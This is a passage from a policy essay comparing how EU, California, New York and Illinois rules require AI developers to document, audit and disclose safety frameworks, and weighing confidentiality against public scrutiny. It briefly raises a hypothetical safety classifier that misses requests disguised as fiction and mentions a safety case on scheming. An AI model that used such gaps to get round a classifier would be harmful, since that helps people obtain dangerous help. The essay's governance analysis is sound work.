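The audit is evidence for the first claim, but nobody has to argue for the second. If the framework promises a test with 300 requests before each release, the auditor can check that the test took place with the right version and number of requests. A company can pass the audit even if the test was poor. A company that promised less may also find the audit easier to pass, much as Moshood and colleagues found little to contradict in a system card with few claims.

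The first claim is still worth checking. For example, an auditor might have caught Anthropic's lapse with its bioweapon filters, but only by examining the traffic as well as the paperwork.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a different industry objection to the audits. A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. His reply addresses whether auditors exist, but two competent firms could still disagree about whether a company had taken "reasonable" precautions.

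Developers write the frameworks, so they partly determine how subjective the audit becomes. An auditor can check a stated miss rate against test records but has to use judgement about a word like "adequate". A framework written as claims with evidence would remove much of TechNet's difficulty, though it would also make failures easier to prove.

### What regulators see and the public does not

The rules differ in who reads each document as well as in what it contains.

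| Document | Operative words | What it calls for | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | "how and why key design choices were made" | Facts, with a short rationale | Product builders; authorities on request |
| EU Model Report | "a detailed justification" | Justification | AI Office in full; sometimes a public summary |
| California framework | "describes how" | Description | Public, with redactions |
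| New York framework | "describes in detail how" | Fuller description | Public, with redactions |
| California and New York transparency reports | "summaries of" | Facts and summaries of results | Public, with redactions |
| Illinois audit | "audits of safety-framework compliance" (National Law Review's words) | Outside check of compliance | State agency and attorney general in full; public in a redacted summary |

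In the EU, the developer sends the Model Report to the AI Office without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect the report. The developer has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the countermeasures, but it need not explain why the risks are acceptable. A developer could therefore justify a model's risks to the AI Office and publish only a description of the model.

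One good reason for confidentiality is that an accurate account of a safeguard's limitations also helps people get around it. A regulator might most need to know that the hypothetical explosives classifier misses half of the requests disguised as fiction, but that fact would be just as useful to someone who wanted to build a bomb. A developer may also be franker about its doubts in a confidential document. If every admission were public, the developer might leave out the conditions under which its justification fails, or describe them too vaguely to act on.

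Legal caution is another reason to publish less. California and New York forbid developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and an explicit claim is easier to prove false than a table of scores. If a developer writes that its classifier misses at most 1 in 100 requests and the true figure is 1 in 40, a prosecutor could cite that claim. Both laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer should find it easier to show this with a written argument and supporting evidence than with only a confident sentence. Describing results without making an explicit safety claim doesn't remove all the legal risk, because a true but selective statement can mislead.

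One argument against confidentiality is that outside readers have found problems in public documents. Outsiders could question OpenAI's 12 unnamed experts and the scope of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming only because the companies had published that information. A regulator may miss problems that many critical readers would notice, and Leveson doubted that regulators had the expertise to review safety cases. Despite its objections to SB 53, Americans for Responsible Innovation credits the law with letting the public and independent experts criticise what companies do.

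California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. But AGORA's copy of SB 53 contains no general duty to send the full text to the state. Large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, but these are exempt from public-records laws. The full reasoning may therefore stay inside the company, where neither a regulator nor the public can test it. This arrangement is weaker and less defensible than the EU's, in which at least one outside body receives everything.

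Two provisions of the Code could make more of a developer's justification public. Developers must give some independent evaluators free access to their models, and they normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. A developer can also satisfy its duty to the AI Office by sending a link to a Model Report on a public website. The Code does not prohibit a developer from publishing its whole justification except the details that would help an attacker, as Anthropic tries to do when it redacts its risk reports.
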